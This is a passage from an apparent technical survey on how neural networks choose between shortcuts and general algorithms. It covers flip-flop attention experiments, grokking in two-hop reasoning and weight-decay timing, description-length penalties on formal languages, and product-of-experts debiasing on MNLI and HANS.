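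Zhou proposes that the network flips the current bit instead of recalling the earlier one. After w 1, w 0 and an undo, both methods give 1. After w 1, w 1 and an undo, the correct answer is still 1, but flipping gives 0. Undos were rare in training and seldom came in succession, so training penalised the shortcut only lightly. The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. A test for flipping was positive in only 38% of the 552 sequences that the network answered correctly. Ten flips also leave the bit unchanged, so flipping alone would score about 50% if the written bits were random.

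### Later retests with other kinds of attention

Opper, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *TRA*, retested the flip-flop task with nine kinds of attention in small four-layer transformers, training each kind from four random starts. All nine answered every ordinary sequence correctly. For six of the nine, the table gives the share of sparse and dense sequences in which the model got every read right.

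| Kind of attention | Dense sequences | Sparse sequences |
|---|---|---|
| No position code | 0.2% | 99.97% |
| Learned code for each position | 27.4% | 90.6% |
| Rotary position code (RoPE) | 100% | 72.8% |
| Forgetting Transformer | 100% | 93.4% |
| Contextual position code (CoPE) | 100% | 95.1% |
| Threshold relative attention (TRA) | 100% | 100% |

These figures are stricter than an error rate per read. A dense sequence contains about 115 reads, so a network that gets 99.9% of reads right would complete only about 89% of dense sequences without error. The first three rows show the same tension between sparse and dense sequences that Liu and colleagues found.

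CoPE, Golovneva and colleagues' method, measures distance by counting only the tokens that a head selects. If a head counts only writes, the last write is always at distance 1, however many "ignore" instructions follow it. In their own test on sparse sequences, the error was 4.9% with CoPE and 20.3% with RoPE, a position encoding common in large language models. Opper and colleagues' figure for CoPE corresponds to the same error.

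TRA first discards every position whose content score is zero or less, then counts distance among those that remain. Discarded positions have a weight of exactly zero, so they cannot dilute the attention. This rule applies to every input, whereas a sharpening penalty directly affects attention only on the training sequences. TRA's perfect score comes from four random starts, which is few for a task whose results vary so much.

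*PaTH Attention* (2025) proves that two layers of another kind of attention can solve the task almost perfectly up to any chosen length. Like the proof for ordinary transformers, this shows that a solution exists, but training may still not find it.

### Varied data and the choice of mechanism

The mixture of flip-flop sequences worked by making the hard cases common. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that varied training data can also make a shortcut harder to learn, even when the data doesn't include those cases.

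In their task, a trigger token appears twice, and the network must answer with the token that followed it the first time. The general mechanism, known as an induction head, finds the earlier trigger and copies the token after it. Every training sequence had ℓ random tokens before the first trigger and another ℓ between the answer and the second trigger. The second trigger was therefore at position T = 2ℓ + 3 and the answer at ℓ + 2, which is (T + 1)/2. With ℓ = 10, these are positions 23 and 12. A network could get every training example right by copying the token at the halfway point, but this shortcut fails when the two runs of random tokens differ in length.

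Kawata and colleagues measure the diversity of the training lengths with a "max-sum ratio",

(largest value of q_ℓ / ℓ) / (sum of q_ℓ / ℓ over all lengths),

where q_ℓ is the share of sequences with gap ℓ. The ratio is 1 if every gap is 10, about 0.14 if gaps from 10 to 19 are equally common, and about 0.04 for gaps from 10 to 109. They prove that a one-layer transformer learns the general mechanism when the ratio is low enough and the positional shortcut when it is too high. The threshold is proportional to 1 divided by the number of possible trigger tokens.

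Each gap length has its own positional shortcut, while examples of all lengths strengthen the same copying mechanism. More varied gap lengths therefore weaken each shortcut relative to the general solution. More trigger tokens have the opposite effect, because they divide the training signal for copying. The proof covers one large training step for each of the two weight matrices in a network whose input includes the previous token's identity. Experiments with standard training showed a similar transition.

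Variety in the data does not always produce a rule that works everywhere. In *Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic*, Yudin (2026) trained small two-layer transformers to read addition problems modulo 97 as text. With a fixed format, they solved 96.8% of new problems, but only 14.9% when filler text moved the problem to other positions. Almost all of those successes were on problems at the very start of the text, where accuracy was 99%, while accuracy everywhere else was close to chance.

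Yudin then placed the problems at character positions 10 to 70, varied the wording and marked where each problem began and ended. Training also penalised differences between the network's outputs for four versions of the same problem. Average accuracy on shifted problems rose to 73.7%, and accuracy on unfamiliar wordings without the markers rose from 1.2% to 80.5%. When only the positions varied, with the same penalty, the two accuracies were 71.7% and 60.3%. Yudin did not test the varied data without the penalty, so the penalty's contribution is unknown.

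The full method solved at least 96.7% of problems at every tested position from 16 to 64, but only 5.0% and 22.3% at positions 0 and 8, which the varied training had left out. The networks had learned to handle a wider range of positions but not to ignore position, and they now failed at the start of the text, where the original networks had succeeded.

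## Two-step reasoning: the timing of weight decay and the limits of what it teaches

Suppose a network has learned that Ana's mother is Bea and that Bea was born in Cork. To say where Ana's mother was born, it could store "Cork" as a separate answer to that question, or it could look up the mother and then her birthplace. Researchers call this task two-hop composition, and they call Bea, who links the two facts, the bridge entity. In these experiments the network must answer without writing down the intermediate step. A general algorithm would combine any two facts the network knows.

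### New combinations of known facts

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer transformer with roughly 57 million weights on invented facts. They gave each of 2,000 entities 20 relations to other entities, for 40,000 single facts in total. The training data included all of these facts, but its two-step questions used only 38,000 of them, so the other 2,000 appeared only on their own.

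This allowed two tests. One combined facts that the network had already seen in other combinations, and the other combined facts that had never appeared in any two-step question.

The network fitted the training data within about 14,000 steps, and until then its accuracy on the first test was at most 9.2%. Accuracy on that test approached 100% after about 50 times as many steps, a clear case of grokking. On the second test, accuracy stayed at zero even after 2 million steps. Larger models learned faster but showed the same difference between the two tests.

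The speed of grokking depended on φ, the number of two-step answers in training divided by the number of single facts they could draw on. With N such facts, a network that memorises everything stores (1 + φ)N items. A network that does two lookups stores at most 2N, because it needs a second copy of each fact that serves as a second step. At φ = 7.2 and N = 38,000, memorising takes about 312,000 items and two lookups take at most 76,000. At φ = 18, the network reached 96.7% on the first test before it had finished fitting the training data.

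Adding entities at a fixed φ made no difference, because both totals grow in proportion. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that the distribution of the data matters, rather than a critical dataset size like the one Varma and colleagues described for modular addition.

Stronger weight decay also made the network generalise sooner on the first test, as the theory of circuit efficiency predicts, but that theory gives no reason to expect the network to succeed on the second test.

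### Why some facts stay out of reach

Wang and colleagues found the circuit by decoding the activations of each layer and swapping activations between questions. The first five layers look up the first fact to produce the bridge entity, and also pass on the second relation. The upper layers then look up the second fact. The bridge entity was already present in the middle of the network before grokking, but it had little influence on the answer. Most of the change during grokking was in the second lookup.

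The network found the correct bridge entity even for the facts it could not combine. The lower layers identified Bea as Ana's mother, but the upper layers had no copy of Bea's birthplace. No two-step training question had required that copy, so storing it would have increased the weight-decay penalty without lowering the task loss. The more general solution therefore has the larger penalty here, and stronger weight decay cannot be expected to favour it.

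Comparison questions avoid this problem. For instance, Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of transformer to identify the younger of two entities, and it could also compare entities whose ages had appeared in training only as single facts. Neither lookup depends on the other's result, so the lower layers can do both at once from a single copy of each fact, and the upper layers need only compare the values.

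In a variant tested on composition, the first four layers shared weights with the last four, so a fact stored in the lower half was also available in the upper half without a second copy. This network did learn to combine facts it had seen only on their own, though much more slowly than it learned new combinations of familiar facts.

### When to apply weight decay

Wang and colleagues kept weight decay on throughout training. Ali (2026), in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, used it for only part of training, in two-layer transformers with about 100,000 weights.

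The task had 16 symbols and eight operations, each a fixed random shuffle of the symbols. If operation 1 turns symbol 3 into 7 and operation 4 turns 7 into 2, the answer to "3, operation 1, operation 4" is 2. The network was trained on all 16 symbols with 45 of the 64 ordered pairs of operations, then tested on the other 19 pairs. It could memorise a table for each training pair, or learn the eight operations and apply them in turn.

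Each run below lasted 20,000 steps. In every run that used weight decay, its strength multiplied by the number of steps was 20.

| Steps with weight decay | λ | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15.1% |
| 0 to 5,000 | 0.004 | 15.1% |
| 100 to 5,100 | 0.004 | 60.7% |
| 400 to 5,400 | 0.004 | 92.8% |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 0.004 | 93.1% |
| 15,000 to 20,000 | 0.004 | 73.5% |
| 0 to 20,000 | 0.001 | 91.2% |

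These are averages over three or four random starts. Applying stronger weight decay for a shorter period of 2,000 steps gave a similar pattern, with 10.3% when it was applied early, 84.7% in the middle and 50.3% late. The total amount of weight decay therefore does not determine the result. Starting weight decay late is much less harmful than starting it early, although the paper's introduction wrongly groups the two at 15%.

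The pattern also appeared in other networks. With four layers, applying weight decay only in the middle of training gave 46 to 54%, compared with 10% for an early period and 15% for constant decay. With gradient descent and momentum instead of the adaptive optimiser, a middle period gave 99%, compared with 32% for an early one and 52% for constant decay. Constant decay may look worse than it is, because Ali reused the strength from the original set-up. Its results also varied between experiments. The same two-layer setting reached 91.2% in one and averaged 77% in another.

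Timing did not help in two other tasks. On addition modulo 67, constant weight decay led to grokking after about 700 steps, while applying it only between 10% and 60% of the way through training led to grokking after about 3,500. Some of that delay may come from the later start. On SCAN, a test in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions, no schedule produced any fully correct answers. Ali concludes that timing matters only where training can reach both the memorising and the general solution.

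### What the theory explains

Ali's explanation begins with the speed at which the two solutions grow. In a toy version, let the network's output be m + w₁w₂, where m is a memorised answer and w₁w₂ stands for two operations in turn. If e is the remaining error, small training steps raise m at the rate e, w₁ at the rate w₂e and w₂ at the rate w₁e. The product then grows at the rate

(w₁² + w₂²)e.

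If both weights start at 0.1, this is 0.02e, so the memorised answer grows 50 times as fast. If they start at 0.05, it grows 200 times as fast.

Once the memorised answers fit the training data, the error is close to zero, so little gradient remains to restore m as weight decay shrinks it. The error then returns, and the slower path can grow to remove it. Memorising also needs separate weights for every pair of operations, so weight decay penalises it more. If weight decay stops before memorising is complete, the fast path recovers first. If it starts too late, according to the theory, the slower path receives too little gradient to take over.

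Ali proves versions of these claims for a simplified model without the nonlinear parts of a transformer. The proofs support the difference in speed, but they don't establish that the model learns to compose. For a given symbol, the model's "reasoning path" produces the same list of numbers for every pair of operations, scaled by a number that depends on the pair, so the path cannot represent the different answers that the task requires.

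The proofs also fit the measurements less well than the paper suggests:

- The theory says that early weight decay has no effect if it ends before the critical period begins, after roughly 200 to 500 steps. The early period in the experiment lasted 5,000 steps, so most of it fell inside the critical period and should have worked.
- With the constants in the paper, the critical period should end 100 times later than it begins, at 20,000 to 50,000 steps. Ali gives 12,000 to 15,000. The later figure would better explain why decay in the last quarter of training still helped.
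- According to the printed update rule, 5,000 steps of weight decay shrink an otherwise unchanged weight by only about 6%. The proof needs the memorising path to shrink by more than half.

The sharp boundary at the start could also arise because strong decay prevents an untrained network from learning anything until the penalty ends. The periods from steps 0 to 5,000 and from steps 100 to 5,100 share 98% of their steps, so the first 100 steps of strong decay seem to do lasting harm. Constant decay of 0.003 or more also reduced accuracy to near chance at the initial weight size used here. A run with the weaker λ of 0.001 during only the first 5,000 steps would help to test this explanation.

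### Initial weight size

The size of the random starting weights affects how fast the two solutions grow, so several researchers adjust it together with weight decay. *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses four operations: add 5, add 1, subtract 2 and subtract 8. It trains models on 14 of the 16 ordered pairs of these operations and holds out the two that combine "subtract 2" with "subtract 8".

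Networks with large starting weights memorised the training data and failed even on new examples of the training pairs. Those with medium starting weights succeeded on the training pairs but not on the held-out pairs, and those with small starting weights succeeded on both. Stronger weight decay moved networks in the same direction as smaller starting weights.

To see whether the successful networks worked in steps, Zhang and colleagues blocked the information about the second operation. Pairs of inputs with the same intermediate value, such as 23 + 5 and 27 + 1, then produced similar activations in networks with small starting weights, but mostly not in networks that had learned only the training pairs. This difference is better evidence for two successive operations than test accuracy alone.

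Ali found the opposite effect, with larger starting weights giving better results. The weights were drawn from a distribution with standard deviation γ/√d, where d is the number of inputs to a layer. At γ = 1.1, all 12 runs passed 50% accuracy on unseen pairs, and the average was 96.6%. At γ = 0.5, only 8 of 12 did, and the average was 64.2%. Ali suggests that small weights slow the general solution so much that it may not form in the time available.

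The two studies tested different ranges of starting weight sizes, which may explain part of the conflict. For a layer with 64 inputs, Ali's weights had standard deviations from 0.063 to 0.138. Zhang and colleagues' formula gives 0.125 for their medium setting and 0.036 for their small one, and the small one is well below anything in Ali's 12-run comparison. The studies also used different operations and training lengths, so neither gives a starting size that could be transferred to another task.

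### Larger models and ordinary text

Zhang and colleagues also tested larger models and more realistic tasks. For ordinary addition of numbers up to 999, they withheld from training every sum in which both numbers were between 400 and 600. Small starting weights or strong weight decay generally led to correct answers in this gap, while the opposite settings left errors. Because the gap lies inside the range of the training numbers, the test does not show whether the networks could add longer numbers.

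COGS tests whether a network can interpret sentences with new grammatical combinations. After 20,000 training examples, networks with either kind of setting exceeded 99% accuracy on familiar combinations, but those with small starting weights and strong weight decay did clearly better on new ones. This comparison changed the starting weights and the decay together, so it does not separate their effects.

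They then trained GPT-2 Medium, a model with roughly 350 million weights, on 40 billion tokens of computer code, with and without Wikipedia text. Smaller starting weights improved next-token prediction, which measures general performance on text rather than two-step reasoning. *Scalable Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning Ability of LLMs* (2025) reports that adjusting the two controls improves language models across a range of model and data sizes. It recommends fixing the rate at which starting weights shrink as the network gets wider, instead of using the same starting size at every width.

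Favouring rules over memorisation may harm a language model, which has to remember many facts that follow no rule. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest that a model could retrieve such facts from an external store.

*Grokking in the Wild* (Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci, 2025) changes the data instead, adding synthetic facts to real ones to raise φ, the ratio that governed the speed of grokking in Wang and colleagues' experiments. They report accuracy of up to 95–100% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions that each require several facts from Wikipedia. Even false synthetic facts could help, and they attribute this to the model being pushed to use the relations between facts. Because the reported gain comes from adding more combinations of facts, it doesn't show how well a model can use a fact that appears in no combination.

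### Circuits that generalise but are not general

In these experiments, weight decay succeeded on new combinations of familiar parts. Wang and colleagues' network had used the relevant facts in other two-step questions. The operations in Zhang and colleagues' held-out pairs had each appeared in both first and second place during training, and Ali's almost certainly had too, since training included 45 of the 64 pairs. A circuit that handles every new combination of such parts can still fail on a fact that it has never used as a second step.

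Sharing weights between layers reduces this limitation but doesn't remove it. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained weight-sharing transformers on the same kind of invented facts until they could combine facts they had seen only separately. They then taught the networks 2,000 new facts. When a new fact was needed for the first step, the networks could often find the bridge entity and complete the answer immediately. When a new fact was needed for the second step, they found the right bridge entity but failed to answer. To succeed, they needed either another long period of training or many more examples that combined the new facts.

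High test accuracy did not guarantee that a network had formed the two-step circuit. In one run, He and colleagues added training questions that used each held-out fact as a second step but never as a first. Accuracy rose late, as in ordinary grokking, but the correct bridge entity did not appear in the middle layers. This network later memorised new facts without learning to combine them with old ones. When the added questions used each held-out fact in both positions, the two-step circuit formed within 300,000 training steps, compared with about a million without the added questions. Long training thus substituted for the missing examples, and the circuits formed either way were equally good at using new facts.

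The second step may be difficult because the network represents Bea differently as an answer and as the subject of a question. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) reports that copying the activation for a bridge entity from one question into another almost never worked before the network generalised. As in Wang and colleagues' network, the later layers had to learn to use the intermediate result.

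Training examples that map an entity to itself, such as "Bea is Bea", may help to connect the two roles. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that a simplified model needs such examples to do two-step reasoning, and does it perfectly with them. The examples make the representation of Ana similar to that of Bea, so what the model has learned about Bea also applies to Ana.

*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) finds signs of a similar link in pretrained language models. After training on the single facts, the models associated a novel with its author's birthplace even when the prompt omitted the word "author", as in "the novel was born in the city of". This link could help with two-step questions, but it is not the general algorithm, because a model that relied on it alone could not distinguish the author's birthplace from the translator's.

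## Formal languages: penalties on description length and on bracket errors

A formal language is a set of strings defined by an exact rule. The language aⁿbⁿ, for example, contains every string of n a's followed by n b's, such as ab and aaabbb. Because researchers know the rule, they can sometimes build a correct network by hand, then test whether training it with a penalty preserves the correct solution. All the networks in these experiments are small.

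The general algorithm for aⁿbⁿ adds 1 to a count for each a, subtracts 1 for each b and ends the string when the count returns to zero. In the experiments below, the network reads one symbol at a time and predicts the next. During the a's, the correct prediction is 70% for another a and 30% for a b, which are the probabilities used to generate the strings. After the first b, the count determines the rest of the string.

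Under these probabilities, only about one string in 200 billion has 73 or more a's (0.7⁷³), so a network that miscounts at that length has practically the same training loss as one that counts correctly. Testing longer strings helps, but no finite test covers every length. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Lin, Bergsträßer and colleagues study when one can compute a length beyond which correct answers are guaranteed. Earlier work found such bounds only for simple programs that correspond to transformers with one layer or, with restrictions, two.

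### Bits for the network and bits for the data

The minimum description length (MDL) principle treats learning as compression. It favours the network H that minimises

|H| + |D:H|,

where |H| is the number of bits needed to write down the network and |D:H| is the number needed to encode the data D with the network's predictions. A symbol to which the network gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a probability of 1/2 costs one bit and 1/8 costs three. The second term is therefore the usual loss, added up over the data and measured in bits, and the first is a penalty. Memorising a detail lowers the total only if it saves more bits in the data than it adds to the network.

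The result depends on how the weights are encoded. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) encodes each weight as a fraction, with one bit for the sign followed by codes for the numerator and denominator. In their worked example, a whole number with d binary digits takes 2d + 1 bits: d ones to mark its length, a zero, and the digits themselves. The weight 1/2 takes 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 bits, while 0.4871, or 4871/10000, takes 1 + 27 + 29 = 57 bits.

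The two standard penalties, L1 and L2, measure the size of the weights instead. L1 adds up their absolute values, and L2, which is closely related to weight decay, adds up their squares.

| Weight | L1 | L2 | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.5000 | 0.2500 | 9 bits |
| 0.4871 | 0.4871 | 0.2373 | 57 bits |

L1 and L2 both favour 0.4871, while description length strongly favours 1/2. (For trained networks, Lan and colleagues round each weight to the nearest fraction with a denominator of at most 1,000. This turns 0.4871 into 472/969, which still takes 41 bits.)

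A small weight can also encode a lot of information. One scheme stores the bits 1, 0, 1 as 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64, and the sum stays below 1 however many bits it stores. L1 and L2 therefore penalise 55/64 less than a weight of 1, although describing it takes 29 bits and describing 1 takes only 7. Lan and colleagues concede that ordinary training would probably never find such weights, but less extreme cases are possible, such as weights fitted to accidental frequencies in the training set.

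### A hand-built counter and the best trained network

Lan and colleagues hand-built an LSTM that keeps the number of a's minus the number of b's in its memory. It was correct for every n from 1 to 1,500, and they say it can be proved correct for any n. They then trained LSTMs of the same size with 3,360 combinations of settings, including L1, L2, dropout and early stopping.

The best of these was trained on strings with n up to 21 and was correct up to n = 72. From n = 73, it ended strings one b too early because its internal count was slightly off. Over the whole test, it predicted 77.3% of the predictable symbols correctly. Its training used early stopping but neither L1 nor L2.

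Lan and colleagues computed the total loss at many points around both networks to see which one each objective favours. The table gives the lowest value near each network.

| Objective | Near the hand-built network | Near the best trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss only | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| With L1, λ = 0.1 | 250 | 16.7 |
| With L2, λ = 0.1 | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| Description length | 3,920 | 5,880 |

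The hand-built network does badly under L1 and L2 because it needs large weights. An LSTM keeps its memory through a "gate", a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the stored value at every step. With an input of 5 the gate is 0.993, so only about half of the stored value remains after 100 steps. Lan and colleagues used inputs of 127, which make the gate almost exactly 1. With smaller weights the count would decay, and the error would show only on long strings. In modular addition, weight decay favoured the algorithm because memorising required larger weights, but here the correct solution has the larger weights.

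The comparison exaggerates the problem, however. A network whose weights are all zero would guess among three symbols and have a loss of 1.10, which is lower than every L1 and L2 total in the table. The hand-built network would beat it under L1 only if λ were below about 0.0003, and Lan and colleagues tried nothing below 0.1. A milder penalty would still favour somewhat smaller weights but might do much less damage.

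The evidence for description length is also weaker than it looks. The hand-built network had the lowest score in its neighbourhood, but Lan and colleagues explored that neighbourhood by changing the weights in random directions. Almost any random change turns a simple fraction into one that takes longer to describe, so nearly any network with simple weights would pass this test, even an incorrect one. A better test would also search over other simple weights.

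### Searching without a gradient

Description length has no useful gradient because it doesn't change smoothly with the weights, as gradient-based training requires. Moving a weight from 0.5 to 0.5001 increases the number of bits needed to encode it from 9 to 57, and a slightly different step can give a quite different number.

Researchers have used a genetic algorithm instead. It picks two networks at random from a population, copies the one with the lower total loss and discards the other. It then changes the copy at random, for example by giving one weight a new numerator or adding a connection, and repeats. Several populations evolve separately and occasionally exchange networks.

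This kind of search can find correct networks from random starts. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021), Lan, Geyer and colleagues ran it on 125,000 networks for 25,000 generations. With 100 training strings of aⁿbⁿ, it found a network that got every predictable symbol in the test right, though its probabilities were slightly off. With 500 strings, it found a network that matched the best possible test loss, and the researchers proved that this network gives the correct probabilities for every n. For aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which requires two counts, accuracy was 96.5% with 100 strings and 100% with 500. The search did not fully solve Dyck-2, the language of correctly matched round and square brackets, where accuracy reached 99.3% with 20,000 strings. In one case, choosing networks by their training score led to a worse network for aⁿbⁿcⁿ, and the researchers acknowledge that penalising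 description length does not rule out overfitting.

### Starting from a correct network

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, tested whether different penalties preserve a correct solution. They used six languages and started each search from a recurrent network that already gave the right probabilities. The languages were aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ, Dyck-1 (one type of bracket), Dyck-2, nested sums such as ((1+1)+1), and a fragment of English with sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep".

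In one experiment, the genetic algorithm could change only the weights. The table shows how many more bits the final network needed to encode the test strings than the best possible predictor would.

| Language | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Dyck-1 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Dyck-2 | 0.0% | 2.8% | 11.2% | 19.5% |
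| Nested sums | 0.1% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 21.3% |
| English fragment | 0.8% | 12.7% | 39.3% | 38.4% |

The networks trained without a penalty were still limited to three times the description length of the correct network. On the last three languages, the networks trained with L1, L2 or no penalty sometimes gave a valid next symbol a probability of zero. The networks trained with a penalty on description length never did so in this experiment.

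When the algorithm could also add and remove units and connections, L1 and L2 generally did worse than description length. On aⁿbⁿ, for example, the excess was 0.1% with description length, 0.2% with L1, 11.4% with L2 and 13.0% with no penalty.

Abudy and colleagues conclude that only the description-length objective behaved properly in all their experiments, but it did not always keep the correct solution. On Dyck-2, the search that could change the architecture replaced the correct 579-bit network with a 327-bit one. The objective favoured the new network because it was 252 bits smaller and needed only about 9 more bits to encode the training data. On the test strings, the new network needed 2.0% more bits than the optimum.

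The weights-only search had found a 490-bit network that predicted as well as the original. If prediction loss grows in proportion to the data, that network would need about 19 times as many training strings to have the lower total. With too little data, this penalty can therefore favour a rule that is too simple.

Some features of the experiment also favour description length. The starting networks for aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ and Dyck-1 came from earlier searches with the same penalty, so they already scored well on it. The nested sums are a fairer case, because the researchers built that network by hand. In the weights-only search, the penalty reduced the network's description length from 967 bits to 635 with no loss of accuracy. Each experiment used a single random seed.

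The tests provide little evidence about how the networks handle very long strings. For aⁿbⁿ, they included values of n up to 1,000 more than in the longest training example, but weighted each string by its probability. A network that gave one correct symbol zero probability in every string with n above 30 would score only about 0.03% worse. For the two bracket languages, the test strings had at most 10 symbols, while training strings could have up to 200.

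### Gradient descent and large models

Abudy and colleagues also trained three of the correct networks by gradient descent, where they could compare only L1, L2 and no penalty. L1 and L2 moved the networks further from the optimum than no penalty did. On Dyck-1, the starting network's excess was 0.8%, and training raised it to 1.0% with no penalty, 5.0% with L1 and 4.4% with L2. They tried only one penalty strength, λ = 1, which was probably too high, because on Dyck-1 both penalties also made predictions worse on the training data.

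Without any penalty, training increased the encoded size of the aⁿbⁿ network's weights from 274 bits to 5,524, although its predictions barely changed. The unpenalised loss does not favour a simple weight such as 1/2 over a nearby decimal, so gradient descent quickly replaces simple weights with ones that take more bits to encode.

The genetic search is too slow to replace gradient descent in large models. Each run used 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours to find networks that can be described in a few thousand bits, while the gradient descent runs took less than an hour on a personal computer. A language model has billions of weights, and a genetic search would have to run many altered copies of it on a large body of text. Abudy and colleagues suggest faster hardware for such searches or a smooth approximation of description length, and note that nobody had yet tested their penalty on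 transformers.

*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that suitable objectives for transformers exist in theory. As computing resources grow, minimising one of them would compress any data set as well as possible, up to a fixed number of extra bits. According to the paper, such objectives may still be hard to optimise, which is the problem that led to genetic search.

### A balance condition for brackets

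Another approach is to work out a property that every correct network must have and penalise violations of it. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2023) does this for bounded Dyck languages, which have several types of bracket and a limit on how deeply they can be nested. After ( [ ] { }, for example, the only closing bracket allowed is ), because the other pairs are already complete. Adding more complete pairs should not change this.

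Their main result concerns transformers with two layers in which the first layer identifies each bracket's type and depth. In the second layer, a bracket with attention score s and information vector v contributes e^s · v to the output, apart from a scaling factor common to all positions. If a matched pair leaves anything behind, many copies of the pair will eventually drown out the bracket that is still open. The two contributions must therefore cancel:

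e^s(open) · v(open) + e^s(close) · v(close) = 0.

Suppose the opening bracket scores 2 and the closing bracket scores 1. They cancel if v(close) is −e, or about −2.72, times v(open). If the string ends in a different closing bracket, these vectors stay the same but the scores may change. If the opening bracket now scores 3, the closing bracket must score 2 for the two to cancel. So the difference s(open) − s(close) must be the same for every closing bracket from which the network makes its prediction. Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition, and they also prove an approximate version for networks that are nearly correct.

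Small violations matter mainly in long strings. If each pair leaves 0.01 units, 13 pairs leave 0.13 and 225 pairs leave 2.25. Wen and colleagues trained on strings of fewer than 28 symbols, which contain at most 13 complete pairs, and tested on strings of 400 to 500 symbols.

Their penalty compares the network's outputs for a string with and without extra matched brackets and adds the difference to the loss. The penalty substantially improved accuracy on the long strings, though they show the size of the gain only in a graph.

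The reason for the gain is less certain. In a second set of experiments, strings could stop before all brackets were closed. The penalty still helped, but how much a network violated the balance condition no longer predicted how well it handled long strings. The penalty may also work by directly training the network to ignore irrelevant brackets, regardless of how its attention scores change.

The condition leaves a network many ways to solve the task. Even a head that attends equally to every position can satisfy it, so the sharp attention that helped in the flip-flop task is unnecessary here. Wen and colleagues found accurate networks with very different attention patterns. Many of these patterns did not resemble the method a programmer would use, which is to keep a list of open brackets and remove the last one when it closes. Someone who looked only at the patterns could easily conclude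 that these networks had not learned the rule.

### What the designer has to know

A designer who penalises description length must decide what counts as simple, but does not need to know the rule of the language. Encoding weights as fractions makes 1/10 simple, whereas binary notation would need infinitely many digits for it. In the 2021 experiments, a linear unit added nothing extra to the description length, and a unit that switches abruptly from 0 to 1 added 8 bits. Abudy and colleagues also let their searches use the special functions in each correct network, such as remainders after division by 3 for Dyck-2. Their experiments therefore relied on some knowledge of the solution, although the penalty did not require it.

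The bracket penalty requires more specific knowledge, namely that complete pairs do not affect which bracket must close next. The designer can apply it with ordinary gradient descent, without knowing which weights or attention patterns the network should have. But a network that gives the same output for every string satisfies the penalty, so the network still has to learn from the task loss which bracket to close. The penalty would also be wrong for tasks where the number of complete pairs matters.

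For ordinary text, a designer rarely knows such an exact rule. *Long-Short Alignment for Effective Long-Context Modeling in LLMs* (2025) uses a looser assumption, that a language model's predictions should have similar distributions for shorter and longer inputs. It penalises differences between these distributions and reports better performance on long texts. The assumption does not always hold exactly, because a distant passage sometimes changes what should come next. A model can also satisfy it without learning any particular algorithm.

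## Sentence-pair classification: penalties built from a model that knows only the shortcut

Researchers sometimes know the shortcut for a task even when they cannot write down the correct rule. They can then train a weak model that has access only to the shortcut and use its predictions to change what the main model learns. Much of the evidence comes from fine-tuning BERT on pairs of sentences. BERT is a transformer with roughly 110 million weights that Google pretrained on ordinary text.

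### Word overlap and the HANS test

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. MNLI, a standard data set with 392,702 training pairs, uses three labels: entailment (the premise implies the hypothesis), contradiction and neutral.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the doctor" but not "The doctor paid the actor", yet a model that only checks for shared words gives the same answer to both.

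Training on MNLI does little to discourage this shortcut. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support it and 261 that contradict it, so it is right for 89% of these pairs. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, only the premise contains a negation, as in the premise "I don't care" and the hypothesis "I care". A model could handle these exceptions by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the first.

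Their test set, HANS, has 30,000 pairs built from 30 templates. The shortcut gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. HANS also covers two narrower versions of the shortcut. In one, the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise ("The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced"). In the other, the hypothesis is a complete clause or phrase of the premise ("If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept").

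BERT scored 84% on MNLI. On HANS, all four models in the study were almost always right where the shortcut gave the correct answer, but mostly scored below 10% where it gave the wrong one. BERT scored 0% on the pairs that swap subject and object. Online workers scored 76% on a sample of HANS, with similar accuracy whether the shortcut was right or wrong, so their mistakes probably had causes other than the shortcut.

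Most of the models largely solved HANS after 30,000 pairs from the same templates were added to their training data. But when McCoy and colleagues withheld some templates, BERT generalised only partly to them. It got 0% on passive sentences that imply the hypothesis, probably because the added data contained only passives that don't, so BERT learned a new shortcut that treated the passive as a sign of non-entailment.

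### The product of experts

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, change the training signal instead of the data. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a bias-only model on features that describe the shortcut, such as how many words the sentences share. It gives each label j a probability bⱼ.
2. Train the main model on the full sentences. For each pair, multiply its probabilities pⱼ by those of the bias-only model and rescale the products to sum to 1. Compute the loss from the result, but update only the main model.
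3. Discard the bias-only model and use the main model alone on new sentences.

The combined probability is

p̂ⱼ = pⱼbⱼ / Σₖ pₖbₖ,

and the method is called a product of experts. He and colleagues proposed the same product independently in 2019.

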